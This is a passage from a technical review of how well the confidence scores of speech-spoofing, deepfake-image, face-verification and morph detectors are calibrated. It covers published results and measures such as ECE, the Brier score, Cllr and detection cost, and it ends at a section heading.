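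Older attacks can also be difficult to detect. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) trained a single model to separate genuine speakers, impostors and spoofs. Scores for six of the seven filtered attacks overlapped with those of genuine speakers, as did scores for speech from MaryTTS, a much older synthesiser. The paper suggests that such attacks may leave fewer stable traces of spoofing. In a later overview also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that filtered attacks and compression by neural networks worsened results among the 53 participating teams.

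The results above measure how well detectors rank samples. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, also evaluates the score values of two detectors. Its developers converted the softmax outputs into log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), allowing for the share of spoofs in the training set, and then fitted a calibration function on the development set. The table shows Cllr, which penalizes misleading LLRs. Lower is better, and a system that always outputs an LLR of 0 has a Cllr of 1.

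| Detector | Scores | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | raw | 4.143 | 5.919 |
| ResNet18 | calibrated | 0.538 | 0.914 |
| SSL-MHFA, built on a pretrained speech model | raw | 0.403 | 1.279 |
| SSL-MHFA | calibrated | 0.076 | 0.564 |

On the evaluation set, the better detector's raw LLRs gave a Cllr above 1, which is worse than ignoring the recordings. Weak discrimination cannot explain this, because a detector with no discrimination still scores 1 if its LLRs are well calibrated. Calibration reduced Cllr to 0.564, still over seven times its value on the development set. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the developers fitted the calibration function to the same development recordings. The evaluation set also adds compressed audio, and Cllr rises when a detector separates the classes less well, so the new attacks account for an unknown part of the increase.

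Kwok, Truong and Yip state in *Robust Audio Deepfake Detection using Ensemble Confidence Calibration* that speech detectors are often overconfident when they misclassify unfamiliar samples. They did not measure calibration, and one of their results suggests that confidence is still somewhat informative in such cases. They trained five copies of a detector on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on a 2021 collection. Using the score farthest from zero for each sample gave an EER of 2.69%, while using the closest gave 3.17%. If large scores were no more reliable than small ones, the two rules should have performed about equally well.

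### An image detector from one test set to the next

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports calibration separately for each image and video test set. Miyachi and Uys both work for BitMind, the company that built the detector. They tested one version, frozen in April 2026, on 19 public datasets with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and no calibration after training. BitMind keeps the model's weights private, but it published the testing code and offered the same version to customers when the paper appeared, so that outsiders could repeat the tests.

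The datasets contain digital fakes rather than masks or paper photos. For a bank, the closest attack is one where someone feeds a generated image into the app in place of the camera's picture. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random fake gets a higher fake score than a random real sample, and ECE is the expected calibration error.

| Test set | AUC | Fakes caught when 1% of real samples raise an alarm | ECE |
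|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage (AI-generated images) | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.029 |
| WildRF (images from Facebook) | 0.999 | 98.8% | 0.134 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 0.915 | 58.0% | 0.070 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | 0.822 | 23.6% | 0.083 |
| RAID, unaltered images | 0.969 | 71.0% | 0.092 |
| RAID, images most strongly altered to fool detectors | 0.695 | 11.4% | 0.217 |
| Sumsub (face swaps, including degraded copies) | 0.872 | 53.2% | 0.479 |

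Better discrimination did not mean better calibration. The detector ranked the Facebook images almost perfectly, but its probabilities were less well calibrated for them than for the Deepfake-Eval videos, where it missed three quarters of the fakes at the strict threshold. On most of the sets of AI-generated or circulating images, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.09.

The 0.479 comes from 1.4 million images, most of them face swaps, that were left in their original form, compressed, shrunk, or enhanced with face-restoration software. Miyachi and Uys call the detector badly overconfident on this set. They report that it classified 67.8% of the original and enhanced images correctly. The average of its success rates on real and fake images was higher, at 80.5%. Because most of the images were fake, this gap means the detector did worse on fakes than on real images. Much of its overconfidence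 therefore probably came from judging fakes to be real.

Part of the gap may come from the prior, meaning the share of fakes in the collection, rather than from image quality. If a detector calibrated for an even mix gives an image a 20% chance of being fake, the same evidence implies a 69% chance in a collection where nine in ten images are fake. At a bank, where spoofs are rare, the same adjustment lowers the probability. The 0.479 is therefore a poor forecast of the error at a login screen, though it does show how misleading good figures on other datasets can be.

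The detector was mildly underconfident on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake media that circulated on social networks. Of the samples it rated about 65% likely to be fake, about 87% were. Miyachi and Uys regard this underconfidence as harmless in content moderation, where removing authentic pictures does harm. It could be harmful for a bank, because a bank that blocked only samples rated at least 80% likely to be fake would let this whole group through.

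The results were similar for photos in which software had replaced only part of the image. For one such program, LaMa, the detector usually scored the fakes above real photos (AUC 0.980), but it missed most of them because only 41% scored above the fixed threshold of 0.5.

A more fundamental failure appeared in a test with 21 image generators. The detector's AUC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for one called Hourglass. Hourglass produces pixels directly, while many of the others generate a compressed representation and then decode it. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step, much as the earlier detector relied on paper texture. But they caution that this doesn't explain every result, because the detector worked well on Imagen 3, which comes from a line of generators that also work directly on pixels. Knowing how a new generator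 works was therefore not enough to predict whether the detector would catch its images.

Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes made more than two months later by participants in a competition that supplies BitMind with training data and pays more for fakes that fool current detectors. The detector caught 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos, and its median stated probability of a fake was 0.98 for the images. This is fairly strong evidence that detectors can catch new fakes, although earlier rounds of the competition had helped train this detector. The test contained no real media, so it cannot show how many real images would have received such scores.

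### Inputs altered to distort confidence

An attacker can also target a classifier's confidence. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) showed that small alterations to an image can drastically change this confidence without changing the predicted class. For one network on the CIFAR-100 photos, the attack raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing any predicted labels. The existing defences and recalibration methods they tried had significant limitations.

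Most of that increase came from lowering the network's confidence in correct answers. Alterations that only raised confidence brought the ECE to 0.124. The network was right about 88% of the time, so even complete certainty would have made it overconfident by only about 12 percentage points on average.

These were general image classifiers, and the size of the effect may differ for biometric detectors. For a bank, the smaller number may matter more. If the bank sends doubtful selfies to a human reviewer, a spoof that the detector narrowly accepts would normally be reviewed, but an attacker who can raise its bona fide score avoids that review. The detector's error rate stays the same because it accepts the spoof either way. Lowering the confidence of correct acceptances would require tampering with customers' own images, which is harder and gains a thief less.

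### Why past attacks do not limit the next one

Attackers can adapt to a detector by repeatedly using the attack it handles worst, as in the ISO/IEC example of ten species of spoof. The rate of confident errors averaged over a test's attacks can therefore be far below the rate the bank sees in use.

Reporting each attack separately solves that problem, but it doesn't account for an untested eleventh attack. More samples of the first ten would make their rates more precise but wouldn't put a limit on the eleventh's rate. The eleventh might be harmless, as most of the new fakes in BitMind's competition were. But an attacker can try several candidates against a similar detector beforehand and keep the one that works best, as the contributors to ASVspoof 5 did to tune their attacks.

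## Borderline inputs: poor images, look-alikes and morphed faces

A bank gets borderline inputs even when nobody is attacking it, such as two blurred pictures that might show one man or two brothers. A calibrated comparator gives such pairs a probability near 0.5, but common ways of turning a similarity score into a confidence often don't.

### Why some errors are unavoidable

Suppose a comparator's genuine scores follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and its impostor scores follow one centred on 0.1. Both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of all attempts are genuine. The curves cross at 0.3. A bank that sets its threshold there rejects 2.3% of genuine attempts and accepts 2.3% of impostor attempts. Moving the threshold in either direction adds more errors of one kind than it removes of the other.

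At any given score, the system must either accept or reject, and it will be wrong whenever the attempt belongs to the other class. The best it can do is choose the more common class at that score. With $\pi$ as the share of genuine attempts, the lowest possible error rate is therefore

$$\int \min\{\pi\,p(s\mid\text{same}),\;(1-\pi)\,p(s\mid\text{different})\}\,ds$$

Near a score of 0.3, either decision is wrong about half the time, so a calibrated system reports a match probability of about 0.5. This doesn't prevent the errors, but the bank can use it to decide which customers to ask for another picture. The probability moves away from 0.5 quickly as the score moves away from 0.3. The LLR in this example is $40(s-0.3)$, which gives a match probability of 0.88 at a similarity of 0.35 and 0.9999992 at 0.65.

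The minimum applies to decisions based on this score. Another comparator might separate the same pairs better by using details that this one discards, but no comparator can recover details missing from the images.

### Confidence as distance from the threshold

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022), in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, start from the observation that errors are most common near the threshold. For a cosine similarity $s$ and a threshold $t$, they define the confidence in the decision as

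$$c=\begin{cases}\dfrac12+\dfrac{s-t}{2(1-t)} & \text{if } s\ge t\\[2mm] \dfrac12+\dfrac{t-s}{2(1+t)} & \text{if } s<t\end{cases}$$

Confidence is 0.5 at the threshold and rises in a straight line to 1 at either end of the cosine scale. With a threshold of 0.3, a similarity of 0.65 is halfway between the threshold and the top of the scale, so the system accepts with confidence 0.75. A similarity of −0.05 is just as far below the threshold, but the scale is longer on that side, so the confidence in the rejection is only 0.63.

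The straight line is convenient but may not match the true frequencies. In the bell-curve example, it gives 0.75 where the correct probability is almost 1. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap on LFW, a standard collection of face photos, where one network was right about 99.6% of the time but had an average confidence of 70.7%. The measure can also be too high. A smaller network that judged whether two people were siblings had an average confidence of 70.3% and an accuracy of 65.3%. Angular scaling calibration, a correction they fitted after training, removed most of the calibration error on both tasks.

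However, such a correction uses only the similarity score, so it gives a sharp pair and a blurred pair the same confidence if their scores are equal. Xu and colleagues warn that two very blurred images can get a high score, and therefore a high confidence, even though they contain too little facial detail to compare.

### Why unrecognisable faces match each other

In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found that faces of different people become similar to one another when they are unrecognisable. They took 10,000 images from a face network's training data and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or covered areas. They then clustered the embeddings. One cluster was more than a hundred times as large as any other and contained unrecognisable faces of many people.

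The same kind of group appeared in a collection of ordinary photos. It mixed blurred, dark and partly covered faces, so images did not have to look alike to have close embeddings. Deng and colleagues suspect this happens because face recognition depends on fine differences, and severe damage moves an image outside the range where the network can represent them, but they did not prove this.

Because of the clustering, blurred images of two strangers can match, and a blurred and a sharp image of the same person can fail to match. In both cases the score may be far from the threshold, which would give the wrong decision a high confidence.

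Deng and colleagues use the cluster itself as a warning. If $f_U$ is the average embedding of unrecognisable faces, scaled to length 1, the recognisability of an image with embedding $f$ is

$$e=1-f_U^{\top}f$$

An image near the cluster has a low value. If either image in a pair falls below 0.60, the system answers "unsure". In one test on IJB-C, a large collection of photos and video frames, the researchers counted every unsure pair as different people. This cut the error rate by 58% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Some genuine pairs must have failed under this rule, but removing false matches between poor images probably allowed a lower threshold for the rest.

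Later work points to the same problem. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found that some hard-to-recognise faces in a very low-resolution dataset lay close to the cluster, and trained a network to move such faces away from it. Grother's NIST presentation *Face Recognition* (2026) shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels producing a high score against a different person. It also shows that both false matches and false non-matches become more common as a head turns to the side. Poor images can therefore let impostors in as well as inconvenience genuine customers.

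### Giving each image a variance

An ordinary face network maps each image to a single embedding, however poor the image. A probabilistic embedding represents an image $x$ by a mean $\mu_x$, which serves as the usual embedding, and a variance $\sigma_{x,l}^2$ in each dimension $l$. The variance should be large when the face is blurred or partly covered.

Xu and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and added a branch that predicts the variances. They trained this branch on pairs of images of the same person. If $d_l$ is the difference between the two means in dimension $l$, and $v_l$ is the sum of the two variances, the training maximises

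$$-\frac12\sum_l\left(\frac{d_l^2}{v_l}+\log v_l\right)$$

The first term penalises small variances when the two means are far apart, and the second penalises large variances. The branch therefore learns to give a large variance to the kinds of images whose embeddings are often far from those of other images of the same person.

These variances make the similarity score uncertain too. For embeddings of length 1, the variance of the cosine is approximately

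$$\sigma_s^2=\sum_l\left(\mu_{y,l}^2\sigma_{x,l}^2+\mu_{x,l}^2\sigma_{y,l}^2\right)$$

Above the threshold, confidence rises by $1/(2(1-t))$ per unit of similarity, so its standard deviation is $\sigma_c=\sigma_s/(2(1-t))$. Xu and colleagues adjust the confidence to

$$\tilde c=c-\alpha(\sigma_c-\bar\sigma_c)$$

where $\bar\sigma_c$ is the average standard deviation in the calibration data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Subtracting $\sigma_c$ alone would lower every confidence and make the system underconfident. Comparing it with the average lowers confidence for poor pairs and raises it for good ones.

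Suppose a sharp pair and a blurred pair both have a similarity of 0.65 and the threshold is 0.3, so both start with a confidence of 0.75. Let $\alpha = 2$ and the average standard deviation be 0.03. If the sharp pair's similarity has a standard deviation of 0.014, its $\sigma_c$ is 0.01 and its confidence rises to 0.79. If the blurred pair's similarity has a standard deviation of 0.14, its $\sigma_c$ is 0.10 and its confidence falls to 0.61.

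Xu and colleagues tested this on IJB-C and FIW, a collection of family photos for judging kinship. Both contain many poor images. When the researchers discarded the least confident pairs first, the error rate among the rest was lower if the confidence included the variance. Ranking pairs by image quality alone worked less well than ranking them by a confidence that also used the similarity score. The table shows the expected calibration error.

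| Confidence | FIW (kinship) | IJB-C (faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated, without variance | 0.1931 | 0.2751 |
| Calibrated, without variance | 0.0259 | 0.0045 |
| Calibrated, $\alpha=1$ | 0.0210 | 0.0098 |
| Calibrated, $\alpha=2$ | 0.0227 | 0.0136 |
| Calibrated, $\alpha=3$ | 0.0327 | 0.0172 |

Moderate use of the variance slightly improved calibration on FIW but worsened it on IJB-C. Xu and colleagues recommend $\alpha=2$ as a compromise between calibration and catching errors. The small calibration errors on IJB-C are less impressive than they look, because its test protocol has about 800 impostor pairs for every genuine one. A system that rejected every pair would be right 99.9% of the time, so the average error is a poor measure of how reliable the acceptances are.

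The formula for $\sigma_s^2$ treats the errors in the two embeddings as independent. The cluster that Deng and colleagues found suggests that blur often shifts both embeddings in the same direction, which raises their similarity. A large variance would still lower the confidence for such a pair, but how much depends on $\alpha$, and the adjusted confidence may not match how often blurred pairs are genuine. It can even fall below 0.5 for a pair the system accepts, as in the example, where a blurred pair with a similarity of 0.4 would go from 0.57 to 0.43.

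### Look-alikes and twins

A clear image can be ambiguous too. *Gallery-Aware Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Face Recognition* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2024) includes a sharp photo with low predicted variance whose similarity was 0.347 to the wrong person and 0.344 to the right one. With a threshold of 0.3, the distance-based measure would accept either identity with a confidence of 0.53, though at most one can be correct. Since every acceptance has a confidence of at least 0.5, the measure cannot reflect uncertainty between several good matches.

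Erlygin and Zaytsev work on systems that search a list of enrolled people. They jointly calculate the probability of a match with each person on the list and the probability that the person being checked is not on it, so a second good match lowers the confidence in the first. A bank that checks a single claimed identity usually doesn't make this comparison, and the customer's look-alike may not be enrolled.

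Identical twins are the hardest common case, making up about 0.7% of people in the United States according to Grother. The largest evaluation of face recognition on twins is a report by NIST (2022), which Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on people who were not twins. At that threshold, most algorithms had a false match rate of 98–99% between identical twins, and the best had 47.5%.

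If such a comparator accepts a customer 99% of the time, her chance of acceptance is 9,900 times an ordinary impostor's, but only about 1.01 times that of a twin whom the comparator accepts 98% of the time. Twins rarely try to log in to each other's accounts, so the bank's calibration could look excellent across all attempts while being badly wrong for a customer whose twin has her phone.

Zang and colleagues tested 12 more recent combinations of training method and training data on photos of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. Accuracy was 73% to 77%, compared with about 97% on standard test sets and 50% for guessing. These results are compatible with the NIST rates because Zang and colleagues chose the threshold using other twins, which makes it much stricter. A bank that used such a threshold for everyone would probably reject many genuine customers.

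The comparators cause part of the overlap between twins' scores. At least one visible skin mark distinguishes the twins in 43 of the 80 pairs. When Zang and colleagues edited the marks out of the photos of three twins, the embeddings hardly changed, so the network barely used the marks. People can do better with good photos. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people averaged 93% accuracy on large frontal images and often relied on moles, scars or freckles.

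One possible cause is that developers commonly mirror training images at random, which discourages a network from learning which side a mole is on. Retraining without mirrored images gave an accuracy of 78.6%, too close to the original to be conclusive. Twins are also rare in the training data. Zang and colleagues suggest, based on experience with beards and sunglasses, that a large training set might need 60,000 to 200,000 pairs of twins, which they consider impossible to collect from real people. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes a network for telling twins apart, says that no existing method fully solves the problem in all conditions.

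Unrelated look-alikes seem to be much less common. One study that Zang and colleagues review found few in its datasets. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so a large database will contain more look-alikes.

### Morphed faces

A morph is an image that blends the faces of two people. In many countries, applicants supply their own passport photos, so an accomplice can submit a blend of her own face and that of a wanted person, who then travels on her passport. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, note that a group of political activists successfully applied for a passport with a morphed photo. An attack detector at the border won't help if it examines only the live image, because that image comes from the living person in front of the camera.

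Scherhag and colleagues tested an open-source comparator and a commercial one at a false match rate of 0.1%. Both accepted every genuine comparison. They also accepted 50% to 97% of morphs in which both people contributed equally, depending on the comparator, the morphing software and the photo collection. When the attacker contributed only a quarter, the rate fell to 2% to 33%, but such a morph looks more like the accomplice, so the passport office is more likely to accept it.

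A morphed photo contains both the traveller's face and someone else's, so neither "same person" nor "different people" correctly describes its pairing with a live photo of the traveller. If the calibration data contain only ordinary pairs, there is no observed frequency to calibrate a morph's probability against. Engineers could add morphs and label them all "different people", since border officers should reject them, but the resulting probabilities would depend on how many morphs they added and how they made them.

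### Morph detectors on unfamiliar photos

A separate detector can instead check whether the passport photo is a morph. Some detectors examine only that photo, looking for traces of blending. Differential detectors also use a trusted live image. Scherhag and colleagues built a differential detector by subtracting a face network's embedding of the live image from its embedding of the passport photo. They then trained a classifier on the difference to give a score from 0 (bona fide) to 1 (morph).

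The detector was trained on one photo collection and tested on another. On FERET, whose live images are fairly consistent, the best version had equal error rates of 0.6–3.2%. On FRGCv2, where lighting and focus vary more, the rates were 3.2–7.1%. A detector that compared skin texture did far worse, with rates of 14–25% on FERET and 40–51% on FRGCv2 (guessing would give 50%).

Even the best version made very confident errors. On FRGCv2, a visible group of bona fide cases had scores near 1, so the detector treated honest travellers as near-certain attackers. In the examples shown, the live images had unusual facial expressions or headgear. On FERET, most of the confident errors were good morphs with scores near 0. Scherhag and colleagues point out that moving the threshold can hardly correct such errors. A threshold high enough to clear the honest travellers would also let through most of the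 morphs.

Calibration after training has a similar limit. If 95 of every 100 cases that score near 1 are morphs, calibration can lower the stated probability to 0.95, but it can't identify the five honest travellers.

As of June 2026, according to Grother, detectors that examine a single photo could work well on morphs from software represented in their training data but still did not generalise to other methods. Differential detectors generalise better because they can compare identities instead of looking for traces of particular software. But they need a live photo, so a passport office that receives only a printed picture in the post cannot use them.

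## How miscalibration is measured

At a threshold of 0.5, an attack detector's error rate is the same whether it gives a spoof a bona fide score of 0.51 or 0.99. A measure of calibration should differ between the two cases, but the most widely used one hardly does when spoofs are rare.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram compares a system's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts labelled decisions into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and plots the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

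The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. If bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $N$ decisions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin. The maximum calibration error is the largest such distance. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a training method for calibrated classifiers, omits the maximum calibration error from its evaluation because a bin with very few samples can determine it.

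Suppose a detector accepts 990 customers with a confidence of 0.999 and 10 spoofs with a confidence of 0.99. All 1,000 decisions fall into the top bin, where accuracy is 0.990 and average confidence is 0.9989. The ECE is about 0.009, which most papers would report as excellent, although the detector was wrong about every spoof.

Narrower bins hardly help. With a separate bin for each of the two confidence values, the gap for the spoofs is 0.99, but spoofs make up only 1% of the decisions, so the ECE rises only to 0.011. In general, errors on spoofs can't add more to the ECE than the spoofs' share of the test set. If one attempt in a thousand is a spoof, accepting all of them with complete certainty adds at most 0.001.

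For a two-class detector, the ECE also depends on which value is binned. The version above bins the confidence in the decision, so a bona fide score of 0.1 (a rejection with confidence 0.9) falls in the same bin as a score of 0.9. Suppose 80% of the samples that score 0.9 are bona fide, none of those that score 0.1 are, and the two groups are equally large. The average accuracy is then 90%, matching the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Binning the bona fide scores themselves gives an ECE of 0.1. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, criticise using the confidence version for two-class problems, where it is unnecessary.

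### The Brier score

A different approach is to penalise each stated probability according to the outcome and average the penalties. If $q_i$ is the bona fide probability for sample $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a bona fide sample and 0 for a spoof, the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. If 70% of a group of samples are bona fide, stating 0.7 for each gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 1 gives 0.30. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a forecaster can bring it to zero by always stating the overall class frequencies.

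The detector that accepted 10 spoofs has a Brier score of 0.0098, only slightly better than the 0.0099 of a system that ignores the samples and outputs 0.99 every time. Ferrer and Ramos recommend dividing by this baseline, which gives a ratio of 0.99 here. The detector's probabilities are therefore barely more useful than none at all, although its raw Brier score looks as harmless as its ECE.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of false certainty because its penalty for a single sample can't exceed 1. A spoof given a bona fide probability of 0.993 receives a penalty of 0.986, and one given a probability of 0.99995 receives a penalty of 0.9999. The second penalty is only about 1% larger, although the odds in favour of "bona fide" are about 140 times as high.

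### Cllr

Cllr replaces the square with a logarithm and evaluates log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) instead of probabilities. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the LLRs of the bona fide samples and $\mathcal{S}$ those of the spoofs, with positive values favouring "bona fide". Wang and colleagues give the formula used in the ASVspoof 5 challenge as

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}}=\frac{1}{2\log 2}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{B}}\log(1+e^{-s})+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\log(1+e^{s})\right)$$

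Dividing by $\log 2$ expresses the penalties in bits. The penalty for an LLR of zero is 1 bit in either class, so a system that always returns zero scores 1. The formula averages the penalties in each class separately and weights the two averages equally, however many samples each class has.

If a spoof gets an LLR of +10, its penalty is $\log_2(1+e^{10})$, or about 14.4 bits. In a test with 100 spoofs, this one error raises the spoof average by 0.144 and Cllr by half of that, 0.072. The better of the two detectors in *WeDefense* had a Cllr of 0.076 on its development set after calibration, so an increase of 0.072 would nearly double it. In a test with 100,000 spoofs, one such error would add only 0.000072 to Cllr, but one per 100 spoofs would still add 0.072.

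The penalty keeps growing with the strength of the false evidence, from 7.2 bits at an LLR of +5 to 28.9 bits at +20. If a detector assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a spoof being genuine, its LLR is infinite and so is Cllr. A single mislabelled recording can therefore ruin a good detector's result.

The 10 accepted spoofs also incur large penalties when their scores are converted to LLRs. If the detector assumed that half of all samples were spoofs, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to an LLR of 4.6 and a penalty of 6.6 bits. Cllr is then 3.32, more than three times the value for a detector that ignores the samples.

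Cllr and the Brier score can both be read as averages over many decision thresholds. Ferrer and Ramos show that the logarithmic penalty, which Cllr uses, gives equal weight to decisions at every probability threshold, while the Brier score gives little weight to those near 0 and 1. They therefore consider the Brier score a questionable choice for high-stakes uses.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

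A high Cllr may mean that a detector can't tell spoofs from bona fide samples, or that it can but reports the wrong numbers. To separate the two causes, testers replace the LLRs with the best possible values that keep the samples in the same order. The Cllr that remains is the minimum Cllr, which measures discrimination. The difference is the calibration loss:

$$C_{\mathrm{llr}}=C_{\mathrm{llr}}^{\min}+C_{\mathrm{llr}}^{\mathrm{cal}}$$

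The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds these best values. It sorts the samples by score and gives each bona fide sample a probability of 1 and each spoof a probability of 0. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one up the list, the algorithm merges the two neighbours and gives both their average. It continues until the probabilities never fall as the scores rise. Here is the result for six samples:

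| True class | Reported LLR | Probability after pooling | Best LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoof | −1 | 0 | −∞ |
| spoof | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| bona fide | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| spoof | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| bona fide | 6 | 1 | +∞ |
| bona fide | 8 | 1 | +∞ |

Only the third and fourth samples are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them. The reported LLRs have a Cllr of 1.37, worse than ignoring the samples. The best LLRs have a Cllr of 0.33, so the calibration loss is 1.04. Most of this detector's loss comes from LLRs that are too high, which a correction after training could largely fix.

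Ferrer and Ramos note that the same pooled values are optimal for every proper scoring rule, so a tester doesn't have to choose a rule before running the algorithm. However, the algorithm uses the test labels. With six samples, it assigns complete certainty to four of them, which no one should expect to hold for new samples. The minimum Cllr is therefore somewhat too low and the calibration loss too high, especially in small tests. Ferrer and Ramos prefer to fit the correction on separate data, or by cross-validation, and to report how much it improves the score. If the correction is poor, this method underestimates the calibration loss.

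Calibration loss can be very small in large tests of well-calibrated systems. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer calibrated a speaker verifier on about 427,000 comparisons from a 2008 evaluation and tested it on 10 million from 2010. Averaged over 25 combinations of recording lengths, Cllr was 0.375 with one calibration method and 0.376 with another, and the minimum Cllr was 0.370. Nearly all of the Cllr came from the difficulty of telling the speakers apart.

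Their formulas can also roughly separate calibration loss from discrimination loss when a paper reports only Cllr and the equal error rate (EER). The better WeDefense detector had an EER of 8.1% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. If well-calibrated LLRs follow bell curves, this EER implies a minimum Cllr of about 0.29. The detector's actual Cllr was 1.279 before calibration on the development set and 0.564 after. Calibration therefore removed perhaps 70% of the calibration loss, and about half of the remaining Cllr came from miscalibration on the new attacks and recording conditions. These estimates depend on the bell-curve assumption, which may fit the scores badly.

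Ferrer and Ramos argue that no one should use a calibration measure to choose between systems. A slightly miscalibrated system that separates the classes well can lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one that separates them badly, and a proper score such as Cllr accounts for both properties. In their view, the calibration loss is only a diagnostic that tells developers whether to add a correction. This is persuasive for ranking finished systems, but a bank that buys a detector can often add its own correction, and then it needs to know how much of the loss that correction would remove.

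### Minimum and actual detection cost

A bank that uses one fixed threshold may care most about errors at that threshold. The ASVspoof 5 organisers set the cost of rejecting a bona fide sample at 1 and the cost of accepting a spoof at 10, and assumed that 5% of samples are spoofs. Among 100 samples, rejecting all 95 bona fide ones would then cost 95, and accepting all 5 spoofs would cost 50. The first figure is 1.9 times the second, so the detection cost at threshold $\tau$ is

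$$\mathrm{DCF}(\tau)=1.9\,P_{\mathrm{miss}}(\tau)+P_{\mathrm{fa}}(\tau)$$

where $P_{\mathrm{miss}}$ is the share of bona fide samples rejected and $P_{\mathrm{fa}}$ is the share of spoofs accepted. Accepting everything costs 1, the same as having no detector.

If the scores are calibrated LLRs, the costs and the prior alone determine the best threshold, which is $-\log 1.9$, or about −0.64. It is below zero because bona fide samples are so common that, even with a tenfold cost for spoofs, the detector should accept a sample with slight evidence that it is a spoof.

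The actual cost is the cost at this fixed threshold. The minimum cost is the cost at the best threshold, which the organisers find using the test labels. The difference is the added cost due to miscalibration at this operating point, and *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, interprets it the same way. The table shows both baselines and five submitted systems. Teams could use only the organisers' training data in the closed condition, but could also use other data and pretrained models in the open condition.

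| System | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | 36.0% | 0.827 | 0.992 | 4.09 |
| AASIST (baseline) | 29.1% | 0.711 | 0.930 | 4.00 |
| T32 (closed, ranked first) | 8.6% | 0.244 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| T24 (closed) | 10.4% | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.42 |
| T45 (open, ranked first) | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36 (open) | 3.4% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27 (open) | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |

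T36 and T27 separated the classes equally well, but at the prescribed threshold, T27 caught most spoofs while T36 was no better than having no detector. Of the 65 entries, 28 had an actual cost of 1 or more, including the winner of the open condition.

Most of these failures probably came from the scale of the scores rather than overconfidence. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1 instead of LLRs. All such scores are above the threshold of −0.64, so the systems accepted every sample. Even a perfect detector that gave 1 to every bona fide sample and 0 to every spoof would have an actual cost of 1 and a Cllr of 0.73. The organisers had encouraged LLRs without requiring them, and they ranked the systems by minimum cost, which ignores calibration, so teams had little reason to convert their scores.

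The baselines' problem was more serious. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a Cllr above 1.45, even if all of them are wrong. The baselines had Cllr values of about 4, so their scores, read as LLRs, often gave strong evidence for the wrong class. T17, an open-condition system, ranked trials well, with an EER of 6.0%, but its Cllr of 2.32 and actual cost of 1 mean that many of its LLRs must have been far too high.

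Calibration lowers the actual cost, but not always to an acceptable level. On the same evaluation set, it lowered the actual cost of WeDefense's better detector from 0.417 to 0.224, and that of its weaker one from 0.887 to 0.723. Later detectors have much lower EERs, but the leaderboard figures quoted in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* don't show whether calibration improved too, because the EER doesn't measure calibration.

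A system can have a small gap between its minimum and actual costs at one threshold and still be poorly calibrated elsewhere. One closed-condition entry had a minimum cost of 0.699 and an actual cost of 0.701, but its Cllr was 1.69. Its threshold was almost ideal for the error costs the organisers chose, but a bank that assigned different costs to errors would use a different threshold and might do much worse.

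A bank that knows only a detector's EER can still check for miscalibration. Brümmer and colleagues prove that the error rate of a perfectly calibrated system never exceeds the smaller of the EER and the share of the rarer class. If 1% of attempts are spoofs and the detector is wrong 3% of the time at the threshold that should minimise errors, its scores are miscalibrated for those attempts, whatever its EER.

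### Why ECE is hard to trust

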